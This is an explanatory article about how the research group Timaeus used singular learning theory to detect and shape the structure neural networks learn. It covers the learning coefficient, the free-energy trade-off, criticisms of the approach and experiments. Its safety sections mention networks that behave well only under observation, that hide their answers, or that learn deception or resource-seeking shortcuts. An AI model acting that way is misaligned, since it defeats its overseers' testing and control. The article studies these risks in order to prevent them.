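# How Timaeus argued that singular learning theory can reduce AI risk

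## Timaeus, singular learning theory and the first case for safety

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organization that tried to make neural networks safer by applying singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to how they learn. When it went public in October 2023, it described its field as technical AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend. Its four founders, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet, came from the group that had published its research programme three months earlier. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, later gave up a tenured post to direct the research. He, Hoogland, van Wingerden and their colleague Marco Cozzi now belong to the founding team of Resolution, a larger nonprofit that Timaeus's researchers formed in June 2026 with a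 team from the UK AI Security Institute.

### Loss landscapes and the learning coefficient

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network is given examples, its errors are scored with a single number called the loss, and the weights are adjusted to reduce the loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The loss landscape is the surface we get by treating each possible setting of the weights as a point on a map and the loss at that setting as the height of the ground. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface.

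The loss is easy to measure, but it is much harder to know what the network computes when training ends. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that this matters for safety because a large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit its training examples perfectly but disagree with one another on other inputs. A network that behaved well under observation may therefore behave differently in use.

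SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of how Bayesian learning works in models of this kind. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. As data comes in, it raises the probability of the settings that predict the data well and lowers the rest, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. Classical statistics describes the posterior for "regular" models, in which each setting of the weights gives a different behaviour and the loss rises in every direction from a single best point, like a bowl. The posterior then forms a bell curve around that point, which narrows as more data comes in.

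Neural networks break both conditions. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is always zero. The network is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two crossing lines, and the weights can move along either line without changing the loss. Degeneracy is this freedom to change the weights while the loss hardly changes, and models that have it are called singular. Watanabe's main theorems about singular models are proved, but their implications for modern deep learning and for alignment were "still speculative" when Carroll (2023) introduced the theorems in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*.

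The theory's central quantity measures how much room there is around a good solution. Choose a small tolerance ε and take the volume of all nearby weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's definition to the neighbourhood of one particular solution, which gives the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Their full formula is

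V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases, so that the logarithm drops out.

Two networks, each with a single weight w, show how the exponent works. If the loss is w², it stays within ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. When the tolerance ε falls from 1 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 2 to 0.02, a factor of 100, while the second shrinks from 2 to 0.2, a factor of only 10. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so a larger share of its interval remains. A lower coefficient means that the weights have more room to vary while the loss stays within a small tolerance.

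A lower λ also means a simpler model. Lau and colleagues show that λ is approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error halves, which is half a bit for a loss of w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the coefficient is the sum of the weights' contributions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives these contributions as 1/2 for a quadratic direction, 1/4 for a quartic one, and 0 for a weight that has no effect. A model with three quadratic weights thus has a coefficient of 3/2. The coefficient falls to 1 if one of the three has no effect, or if all three matter but two are quartic. It is therefore half of an effective parameter count, and it can take fractional values that no ordinary count would give. In the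 two-weight network above, where the loss is proportional to a²b² and the terms do not separate, the coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular model with two weights.

The coefficient does not depend on steepness. The valley 100w² is ten times narrower than w² at every tolerance, but it narrows at the same rate as the tolerance shrinks, so its coefficient is still 1/2. Equal coefficients also don't show that two solutions work alike, since the two different landscapes both have a coefficient of 1. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, therefore proposed the LLC as a coarse test, in which different values show that two models differ in kind but equal values don't settle whether they do.

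Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by randomly varying the weights near a solution, with a pull that keeps them close, and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates a large volume of low-loss weights nearby. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the method on deep linear networks, a simplified type whose exact LLC is known from theory, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They could not check it the same way on the deep nonlinear networks used in practice, because no exact values were known. Hoogland and van Wingerden warned that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and are sometimes negative, though the true LLC cannot be.

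This geometry can lead to sudden change through its effect on the posterior. Suppose one solution is simple and slightly inaccurate but fills a large region of parameter space, while another is accurate but fills a small one. With little data, the difference in accuracy has little effect, and the simple solution holds most of the probability. More data lowers the error a solution can have while keeping a large share of the probability. Once that tolerance drops below the simple solution's error, the posterior shifts very quickly to the accurate one. Watanabe's free energy formula makes this trade-off between accuracy and volume exact. Such a shift is a phase transition in SLT, and regular models do not have it because their posterior only narrows around one point.

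### The agenda of July 2023

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) based a plan for AI safety on this picture. The post came out of a summit between SLT researchers and alignment researchers. Interpretability is the study of what networks compute internally. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, usually tries to identify the concepts a trained network represents and the circuits of weights that process them. Developmental interpretability would follow these concepts and circuits as they form during training, one phase transition at a time.

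The name refers to developmental biology, which explains an adult organism through the steps that lead to it from the embryo. In the post's example, every mouse is unique, but all mice have organs that fit together in the same way, and this regularity makes a science of biology possible. The hope was that networks with similar data and architecture also grow similar internal parts. The comparison goes back to the mathematician René Thom and the biologist C. H. Waddington. The post credits Thom's *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972) as an inspiring if controversial model, and the 2024 paper on transformers cites both men for the idea that degeneracy in a landscape governs development in stages. The comparison gave the programme a method to copy, but only experiments could settle whether networks really develop this way.

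The safety argument begins with the claim that internal structure forms in phase transitions during training. The two main examples were toy networks that learn to store more features than they have dimensions, and the induction head, a component of language models that continues a repeated pattern (after "A B" earlier in a text, it predicts "B" when "A" appears again). Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of what a network knows, though not necessarily all of it, forms this way for transitions to serve as an organizing principle. They made testing this an immediate priority.

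The next step in the argument is that SLT supplies quantities that can detect the transitions. The post names the learning coefficient, which it calls by an older name, the real log canonical threshold, and the singular fluctuation, which tracks how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. Both come from the theory of Bayesian learning, so applying them to ordinary training relies on a conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen there are phase transitions in SLT's sense. In September 2026, Levine still considered the connection to gradient descent a central open question.

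Hoogland and colleagues took it as settled in program verification that checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to establish that a system does what its makers think. An evaluator might want to know whether a model works out an answer and then obscures it, or whether it can tell training from deployment. If a measurement showed that something had changed at a certain point in training, and in a certain subset of the weights, evaluators could concentrate the laborious work of examining the network there. Ideally, developers would also prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the run when they detected the transition.

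The last step requires much more than the earlier ones. The LLC of a whole network is a single number. A jump in it may indicate that a new structure has formed, but not whether that structure serves deception or grammar. A developer who stopped training at every jump would also stop the model from acquiring induction heads, so someone has to interpret the change first. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know how to devise finer measures, or what kind of mathematical object the emerging structure was.

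They also distinguished a "mundane" form of the aim from a "profound" one. The mundane form is to detect structural changes, locate them in the weights and relate them to what the network already computes, in order to support evaluators and mechanistic interpretability. In the profound form, the history of transitions would itself explain the finished network. This idea was modeled on the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, under which a program can be identified with a record of how it was built, step by step, from basic elements by fixed rules. A network's transitions would correspond to the rules. Together with learned knowledge that is more perceptual and less universal, they would make up the network's underlying "program". The mundane aim could succeed even if the profound one proved illusory.

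Hoogland and colleagues describe four ways the agenda might fail. Transitions could be too infrequent, with large structures such as induction heads forming abruptly while almost everything else develops gradually. They could be too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out the important ones. They could be too large, each involving most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole network again each time. Or they could be too isolated, so that researchers would understand the parts separately but not how they combine.

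The first two failures would do the most damage, because a detector that misses most of what matters, or that goes off constantly, is useless even for the mundane purpose. If transitions were too large, evaluators would know when to look but not where. If transitions were isolated, the profound aim would fail, but the detector would still work for single transitions. The post offers evidence mainly against the third failure, oversized transitions. Networks can learn well when training may adjust them only within a very low-dimensional subspace, and many still work after a large share of their weights is removed, which suggests that learning is fairly local. For the other failures, the plan set aside six months of "sanity checks" on known examples.

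### Responses to the agenda

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the case was stronger than the post suggested. Between transitions a network changes slowly enough for observers to see where its behaviour is heading. Extrapolation breaks down at transitions, so those are the points that safety researchers most need to detect. On this argument, the "too infrequent" objection loses much of its force, because it is enough that the dangerous surprises arise abruptly, even if most structure does not. Hoogland and van Wingerden relied on the same assumption that autumn when they wrote that most of the risk lies in sudden, undesired changes to a model's values, capabilities or behaviour.

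The weak point is the assumption that slow change is visible. People would notice a gradual shift in a network's dispositions only if they measured the right thing, and the agenda had started from the premise that inputs and outputs do not reveal enough. A reader of Hoogland and van Wingerden's post also questioned the other assumption, that dangerous capabilities arrive in discrete transitions. The reader's counterexample was grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples jumps long after it has mastered its training examples. Even then, the reader argued, the part of the network that generalizes seems to grow continuously.

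Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reviewed the agenda around the end of 2024 and called it one of the most interesting in the field. But Kosoy doubted that phase transitions should be its central object, and thought it should focus instead on SLT's potential to explain why deep learning generalizes, "phase transitions or no". Developers need to know under what conditions the behaviour they train into a system will carry over correctly to new circumstances, or at least not fail catastrophically. A sufficiently universal theory might even help specify how a machine could infer human values, since people's behaviour also comes from a learning process.

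The learning coefficient, λ, does bear directly on generalization. As Furman and Lau explain, Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on fresh data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the coefficient reduces the excess error as much as doubling the data. That result applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, but alignment also depends on how models behave in situations unlike any in training. Kosoy named two further gaps. The relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent was unresolved, and SLT, which applies equally to all singular models, gave no account of what distinguishes real neural network architectures from arbitrary ones.

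Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could predict a transition. In grokking, for instance, could they inspect a network and find the algorithm it would later adopt? Samin suspected that such an algorithm forms in the weights well before it affects the output, and that a method that detects it only when performance improves would miss most of the process. Samin also wondered whether predicting transitions would help people build more capable AI.

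Murfet found the intuition reasonable but had no strong opinion on it. Murfet replied that performance on training and test data lags behind the transition, and that in the group's limited experience the learning coefficient signalled a change earlier, for example in the toy networks. Murfet did not know whether it did so early enough to catch structure as it began to form, but guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the new structure, with no need to replay training step by step. Murfet did not address the question about capabilities in the reply.

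The uncertainty affects the two interventions in the agenda's ideal case differently. A developer who learns of a harmful change while it is under way, or shortly afterwards, can still stop training and return to an earlier saved copy of the network. Preventing the change requires a warning beforehand, which Timaeus could not promise in 2023.

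## The theoretical argument: why training can settle on an unintended solution

A developer who cannot count on a warning during training can try to predict before training which solution the data will produce. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-written by three of Timaeus's four founders, argues that alignment depends on learning to do this. The 2023 agenda was organized around phase transitions, but this paper addresses the broader subject of how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

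### From training data to behaviour

Developers align today's language models largely by changing what the models learn from. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on tasks paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of several answers is best and reward the model for producing answers like the ones people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat these methods as ways of shaping the data distribution. They use "data distribution" broadly, since in RLHF the model writes the text it learns from.

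Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, made the same point by comparing alignment methods with ordinary training methods. Predicting the next word of internet text gives a model its general abilities, while predicting the next word of chosen demonstrations makes it more helpful or cautious. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and is called RLHF when the reward comes from human preferences. When a listener asked why data should matter more than architecture or computing power, Hoogland answered that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

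However, the training data do not fully determine what a network learns. In the experiments in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), a network must judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. If every badly nested string in the training data has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the network can score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. These rules give different answers for a string such as "))((", but nothing in training shows which one the network has learned.

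A single test on that string would be enough, but the tester has to know which input to try, and nobody can list every situation a general-purpose system will meet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore agree with the 2023 agenda that behavioural tests alone cannot show that a system is safe.

Timaeus also holds that differences in generalization come from differences in internal algorithms. In one sense this must be true, because a network's computation determines its output on every input. The more substantive claim is that these differences are orderly enough for researchers to find them and use them to predict how a network will generalize. The position paper supports this claim with examples from mechanistic interpretability, such as circuits for particular language tasks, but does not prove it in general.

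### The free energy formula

More data would solve the bracket problem, since a few strings like "))((" would raise the counting rule's loss. But according to SLT, training can settle on an unintended solution even when the intended one has the lowest loss.

Let ℓ(w) be the average loss of the weights w on n training examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answers. Let φ(w) be the prior, the probability assigned to w before any data. The posterior probability of a region U of parameter space is then proportional to

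Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n·ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over U. It adds up all the settings in the region and gives more weight to those that fit the data well.

The volume law behind the LLC gives the approximate size of this integral. Suppose u is the best setting in U. Settings whose loss exceeds that of u by much more than 1/n add almost nothing, because the exponential makes their weight tiny. The rest lie within a tolerance of about 1/n, and by the definition of the LLC they fill a volume roughly proportional to (1/n)^LLC(u). Multiplying this volume by the weight at u and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, to leading order:

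F(u) = n·ℓ(u) + LLC(u)·log n

The logarithm is natural, and lower free energy means higher posterior probability. This sketch shows where the two terms come from. Watanabe proved the full expansion under technical conditions, and the remaining terms grow no faster than log log n.

For a competing solution v in a region V, subtracting one free energy from the other gives the posterior log-odds:

log [p(U)/p(V)] = F(v) − F(u) = n·[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [LLC(v) − LLC(u)]·log n

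Suppose u is simpler and v is more accurate. The first term then favours v and grows in proportion to the data, while the second favours u and grows only with the logarithm. The simple solution holds more of the probability as long as

n / log n < [LLC(v) − LLC(u)] / [ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)]

With enough data the accurate solution always wins, but the formula allows a long period in which it does not.

### An illustrative example

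Suppose that a simple, misaligned solution has a loss of 0.12 and an LLC of 10, and that a complex, aligned one has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 60. These numbers are invented. The simple solution's loss is 0.02 higher for each training example, but its complexity term is 50·log n lower. The table gives both differences in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

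| Training examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Its saving in complexity | Log-odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 460.5 | 260.5 |
| 25,350 | 507 | 507 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 575.6 | −1,424.4 |

At 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the simple solution by about 260 nats, or odds of roughly 10^113 to one. The two solutions are equally probable near 25,350 examples, and at 100,000 the posterior favours the complex solution by about 1,424 nats. The complex solution is the aligned one, and it has the lower loss throughout. A developer could therefore specify the right behaviour perfectly, in the sense that only that behaviour minimizes the loss, and a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples would still almost certainly end up with the simple solution.

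The loss gap of 0.02 is an average, and it might come from one example in a hundred on which the simple solution does worse by 2 nats. If such examples were half as common and the LLCs stayed the same, the two solutions would tie at about 54,500 examples. If they never appeared, the gap would be zero and the simple solution would stay favored with any amount of data. Cases that distinguish a value from a shortcut may well be rare, since a good shortcut works most of the time.

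Wang and Murfet suggest that an agent rewarded for finding cheese, which is usually in a corner, may learn to go to the corner because that policy is simpler. A reward model, the network that scores answers in RLHF, may likewise learn to score longer answers higher. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this problem to be serious for human values because they involve many special rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. They also worry about simple patterns that recur throughout the data. For example, gaining resources or control helps with many different goals, so a network might represent that strategy simply and use it where nobody intended.

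The alignment argument depends heavily on which solution is simpler, and the theorem does not determine this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that shortcuts need fewer effective parameters, but they do not compare the LLCs of aligned and misaligned solutions in a language model. A network that already represents what people want might instead need little extra structure to act on it, in which case the same preference for simplicity would help alignment.

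Reinforcement learning needed a separate theory because an agent's actions affect the data it later learns from. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved that the LLC also governs a generalized posterior over policies. Their version replaces loss with regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best available one. The result extends the trade-off to agents, so a simple policy with high regret can hold more posterior probability than a complex policy with low regret.

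### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

These theorems concern Bayesian learners. Real training follows one path through the landscape, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it does not necessarily lead to the settings with the highest posterior probability. Kosoy's review of the 2023 agenda similarly objected that ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SLT needs to be extended to gradient descent or another algorithm that a computer can run. Kosoy suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long such an algorithm takes to approach the posterior, much as the learning coefficient controls how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

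The position paper connects the two by hypothesizing that, as training proceeds, gradient descent favours the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior with a growing number of examples. Gradient descent would then favour the simple solution for some interval of training steps. Small transformers trained on regression problems do approach a simpler solution before a more complex one, as the hypothesis predicts. Hoogland and colleagues had argued for the connection in 2023 on the grounds that the posterior and gradient descent have a "common cause" in the geometry of the loss landscape.

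Even if the same cause shapes both gradient descent and the posterior, they may favor different solutions. Gradient descent may never reach a region that holds most of the posterior probability, or it may stay in a simple solution after the posterior has shifted to another. The second case would be worse for safety than the worked example, because more data would not necessarily correct the mistake.

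Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, narrowed the gap by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. They showed that, under their assumptions, the distribution of weights produced by gradient descent settles locally into a Bayesian posterior modified to reflect which regions training can reach. However, their derivation requires the LLC to be roughly constant across the region, so it doesn't establish which of two distant solutions, with LLCs of 10 and 60, gradient descent would reach.

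Another difference, noted in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), is that SLT studies the loss over the whole data distribution as the sample grows, while gradient descent works with the loss on a fixed sample. The paper analyses the fixed-sample loss for small learning rates, and leaves open whether similar geometry explains movement among settings near a minimum but not exactly at one. Wang and Murfet wrote in January 2026 that the link between gradient descent and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

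### Finite data and many parameters

Dmitry Vaintrob's objection would apply even if neural networks were perfect Bayesian learners. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he agrees that Watanabe's formula becomes exact for a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. But networks have many parameters, and the amount of data needed to guarantee a good approximation could, in the worst case, be exponential in a power of the number of parameters.

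The theory also relies on exact degeneracy, which a tiny change to the loss can destroy. For example, adding 0.0001w² to the loss w⁴ raises its learning coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to the minimum. It dominates only where the loss is within about 10^−8 of its minimum, so a learner would need more than about 100 million examples before 1/2 described its behaviour. With fewer examples, 1/4 describes it better, even though the theorem about infinite data gives 1/2.

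Vaintrob offers two cases in which the approximation fails for more realistic problems. One is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Other researchers had used a method from statistical physics to work out its Bayesian solution, and found that each neuron in effect draws its weights at random from a fixed distribution. The main term in the free energy comes from the combined freedom of all the neurons. SLT requires this term's coefficient to be a rational number, but here it need not be.

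The other case is approximating one large weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. SLT gives a clear answer if the matrix acts strongly in some directions and not at all in the rest, but in trained networks the strengths tend to fall off gradually. Vaintrob reports that treating the small strengths as zero gives the wrong result for how free energy grows with the amount of data, though the post omits much of the calculation.

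Vaintrob considers Timaeus's measurements of how networks respond to small changes valuable, but thinks they support a thermodynamic description of learning in general without confirming SLT in particular. This criticism undermines the worked example's exact crossover at 25,350 examples much more than the underlying idea. Training can still settle in a region with slightly worse loss because that region contains far more good settings, even if λ·log n is the wrong formula for its advantage.

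### The S4 correspondence

Even with a reliable formula for choosing between two known solutions, a developer would still need to know what solutions a dataset makes possible and how to recognize one inside a network. For this, Timaeus relied on a broader hypothesis, later called the S4 correspondence. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) proposed that four kinds of structure correspond: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the course of learning, and the algorithms in the finished network.

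In Hoogland's account, the data and the architecture determine the shape of the loss landscape. The landscape and the optimizer then determine the path training takes, and therefore the final weights and the algorithm they encode. For example, repeated phrases in a language model's training text would affect the landscape's shape around certain weights, which would affect when an induction circuit forms and whether it is present at the end of training.

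The sequence describes any training run in a weak sense, because data influence the weights through the loss. The stronger hypothesis is that each kind of structure leaves enough trace in the next for researchers to work backwards. Wang and colleagues claimed only to begin establishing this, for small two-layer transformers. They were encouraged by famous correspondences in mathematics and physics, where understanding one kind of object helped explain another, but those successes are not evidence about neural networks.

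Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the two uses of this idea as learning to read and learning to write. Reading means inferring a network's algorithm from the geometry around its weights. It relies on the hypothesis that this geometry reflects the algorithm, which is called structural Bayesianism. For example, a "dead" neuron always outputs zero, so the weights that carry its output to later neurons can take any value without changing the network's output. The unused neuron therefore appears as a degenerate direction in the landscape.

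Working from geometry back to algorithm is harder, since different mechanisms can have the same LLC. Researchers therefore need many measurements in place of one. Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities, which record how different parts of the network respond when training gives slightly more weight to particular data. If μ is a list of structural measurements, h describes the mixture of training data and χ is the table of susceptibilities, then for very small changes

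dμ = χ·dh

Writing uses the same equation in reverse. The developer chooses a desired change in structure, dμ, and solves for the smallest change in the data, dh, that comes closest to producing it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and have tried it on small networks. The mathematics also shows that reweighting the data cannot produce the desired change in a structure if no available change in the data affects that structure.

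Suppose writing were applied to the worked example, and a developer found data that raised the LLC of the misaligned solution from 10 to 40 and left everything else unchanged. The two solutions would then tie at about 9,100 examples instead of about 25,350, and at 10,000 examples the aligned solution would be favored by about 16 nats. The aligned solution had the lower loss before the change too, but it would now need less data to be favored.

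The equation is exact only for infinitely small changes, while a useful intervention has to be larger. Someone also has to specify the structure they want. Wang and Murfet give the example of a model in which no component responds to patterns of deception in the data. This may be easier to state than a complete account of good behaviour, but a developer would first have to identify those patterns correctly. A model might also need to understand deception to recognize it in others, so removing every response to it could be the wrong goal.

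### Is such understanding necessary, and is it possible?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to the approach. One is that theory may be unnecessary, since machine learning reached its current abilities largely by trial and error and alignment might progress the same way. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error but needed thermodynamics as pressures and temperatures rose, and that nuclear power plants could not operate safely without deep theory. Advanced AI, they argue, may likewise push the world into conditions far from those in its training data.

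Hoogland based the comparison on an 1817 boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich, which killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended replacing cast iron with wrought iron, adding safety valves, and testing boilers under pressure. Hoogland likened these measures to more interpretable designs, guardrails, and tests for dangerous capabilities. A deeper theory of heat followed decades later, and Hoogland hoped SLT could start a similar change in AI.

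The comparison with thermodynamics is partly mathematical. The weight exp(−n·ℓ(w)) has the same form as the probability of a physical state at a given temperature, and in both subjects free energy balances a measured quantity against the number of ways to achieve it. The historical lesson is only an analogy. It shows that safety engineering has sometimes needed theory, but the committee made its recommendations before thermodynamics existed. Boiler explosions were also obvious, whereas a model that behaves well only when observed could leave engineers with no failures to learn from. That difference strengthens the case for looking inside networks, but it does not show that SLT is the right way to do it.

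The other objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand well enough, in which case effort would be better spent on policy and on guardrails around deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that interpretability researchers have already found rich structure in large language models, and that larger models might be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler, shared representations. They cite the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed less accessible than anything else in the universe, yet could be studied through theory and its effects on the surface. They still concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

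## The experiments: measuring and changing what a network learns

Timaeus and its collaborators tested this argument mainly on networks small enough for people to work out what they had learned. Up to 2025, the researchers mostly measured the LLC to see whether it changed as a network acquired new structure. In 2026 they also altered the training data to see whether they could choose that structure.

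### How researchers estimate the LLC

Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights, w*, and take many small steps away from them. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. Statisticians call this stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the loss limits the random movement.

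The single-weight networks from earlier show why this works. Without the pull, the samples have an average loss of 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w², and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the same values the volume calculation gave.

The pull breaks this agreement. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues measured Pythia, a family of open language models, with nβ set to 30 and the strength of the pull set to 300. At those settings, even a perfect sampler would give about 0.08 for w² and 0.48 for the steeper valley 100w², although both have a true coefficient of 1/2. Real samplers add further errors, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that no theorem guarantees they converge.

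### Toy models and small transformers

The estimates had proved accurate on deep linear networks, but those networks test only the measurement. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the link between the posterior and ordinary training in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to represent six features in two dimensions. Gradient descent moved these networks abruptly from one arrangement of the features to another. In every transition they recorded for this case, the loss fell and the learning coefficient rose. The free energy formula predicts a phase transition in the posterior under just those conditions, if its smaller terms can be neglected, and the researchers found evidence of matching Bayesian transitions for several of the jumps. The prediction is most reliable for transitions that need a lot of data, because the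 smaller terms then have little effect.

The 2024 study of transformers by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, later retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the idea to language models. Its main model had 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which select which earlier words to use. The researchers trained it on ordinary text for 50,000 steps and used changes in the LLC to divide training into five stages. In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reported that the LLC revealed boundaries between stages even where the loss curve did not. This is the most direct evidence for the detection step in the safety argument. However, the researchers had to separately match the stages to patterns such as common word pairs and induction.

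Wang and colleagues introduced refined versions of the LLC to find where in the network a change happens. One varies only the weights of a single attention head, and another measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. In the same small transformers, the curves for different heads began alike and then diverged according to the role each head took on, such as continuing repeated phrases or matching brackets. Some heads also specialized in code or in natural language. These measures partly solved the problem from 2023 that a single number for a whole network cannot locate a new structure, though only in a model with 16 heads, which the researchers could study one by one.

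In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next output in a list of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. There are two known solutions to this task. A network can use ridge regression, a general method that works for new rules, or it can memorize the rules used in training and work out which one applies. The networks memorized when there were few training rules and generalized when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and later abandoned it for memorization. The memorizing solution fits the training data better, but its LLC rises with the number of rules, so the result agrees with the trade-off between loss and complexity. It also shows that the solution favoured early in training can be the one that generalizes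 better, so a preference for simplicity does not always work against the developer.

### Larger language models

Timaeus thought these studies validated the basic science but did not show that the methods would work on frontier models or improve safety. By early 2025 it had estimated LLCs for models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples were often enough to get consistent results, although the number of parameters might suggest that far more would be needed. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, because a biased sampler can repeat the same error.

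Urdshals and colleagues turned to compression for an independent check. If the weights can vary widely without raising the loss, it should be possible to store them less precisely. They rounded the weights of Pythia models to fewer and fewer possible values, and recorded how many values a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 0.5. They did this at successive points in training for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

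Models with higher estimated LLCs needed more values. Over selected ranges of training, a straight line accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation. But both quantities rise during training, and plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves, so the correlation does not show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the number of training steps does. When the researchers instead compressed models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the expected relation mostly held but flattened late in training for the largest model. Results from removing attention heads were too irregular for the comparison.

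In the same study, the estimated LLC rose smoothly over training in the Pythia models larger than 70 million parameters, so an evaluator who watched only the LLC of the whole model would have seen no jump to investigate. The measured checkpoints were far apart and could have missed brief changes, and individual heads might still develop in stages.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues tested their extension of the theory on a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The network first learned to move the mouse up or left at random, which takes it to the corner wherever the cheese is. Later, the mouse still headed for the corner but collected the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret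 fell sharply at each change, while the estimated LLC rose.

This supports the claim that training can pass through a simple, wrong policy before it reaches a more complex, better one. It offers less support for using the LLC as an alarm, because the same transitions were visible in the regret. However, the researchers could calculate regret exactly only because the grid has just 14,520 possible states, and developers have no such measure for a general-purpose agent. One result also suggests that the LLC can reveal changes that behaviour does not. In every run that reached the final policy, the LLC then declined gradually while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so the network was apparently changing how it represented the same policy.

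### Choosing data to change structure

Wang and Murfet calculate susceptibilities from weights sampled in the same way. Let φ be any property that they can measure at each sampled setting, such as the extra loss from varying one attention head. The susceptibility of φ to a training example x is

χ(x) = −Cov[φ, ℓ(x) − L]

where ℓ(x) is the loss on that example, L is the average loss on the data, and Cov is the covariance across the samples. Suppose there are only two samples. In one, φ is 2 and the loss on x is 1 above average; in the other, φ is 0 and the loss on x is 1 below average. The covariance is 1, so χ(x) is −1. Giving x more weight makes the second setting more probable, because it predicts x better, and the expected value of φ falls. The researchers can therefore predict the effect without training the network again.

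These numbers form the table χ in the patterning equation, with a row for each property and a column for each example. The researchers solve the equation with the table's pseudo-inverse, a standard matrix operation. If the rows for two properties are uncorrelated and equally large, the researchers can raise one property and lower the other by changing each example's weight in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

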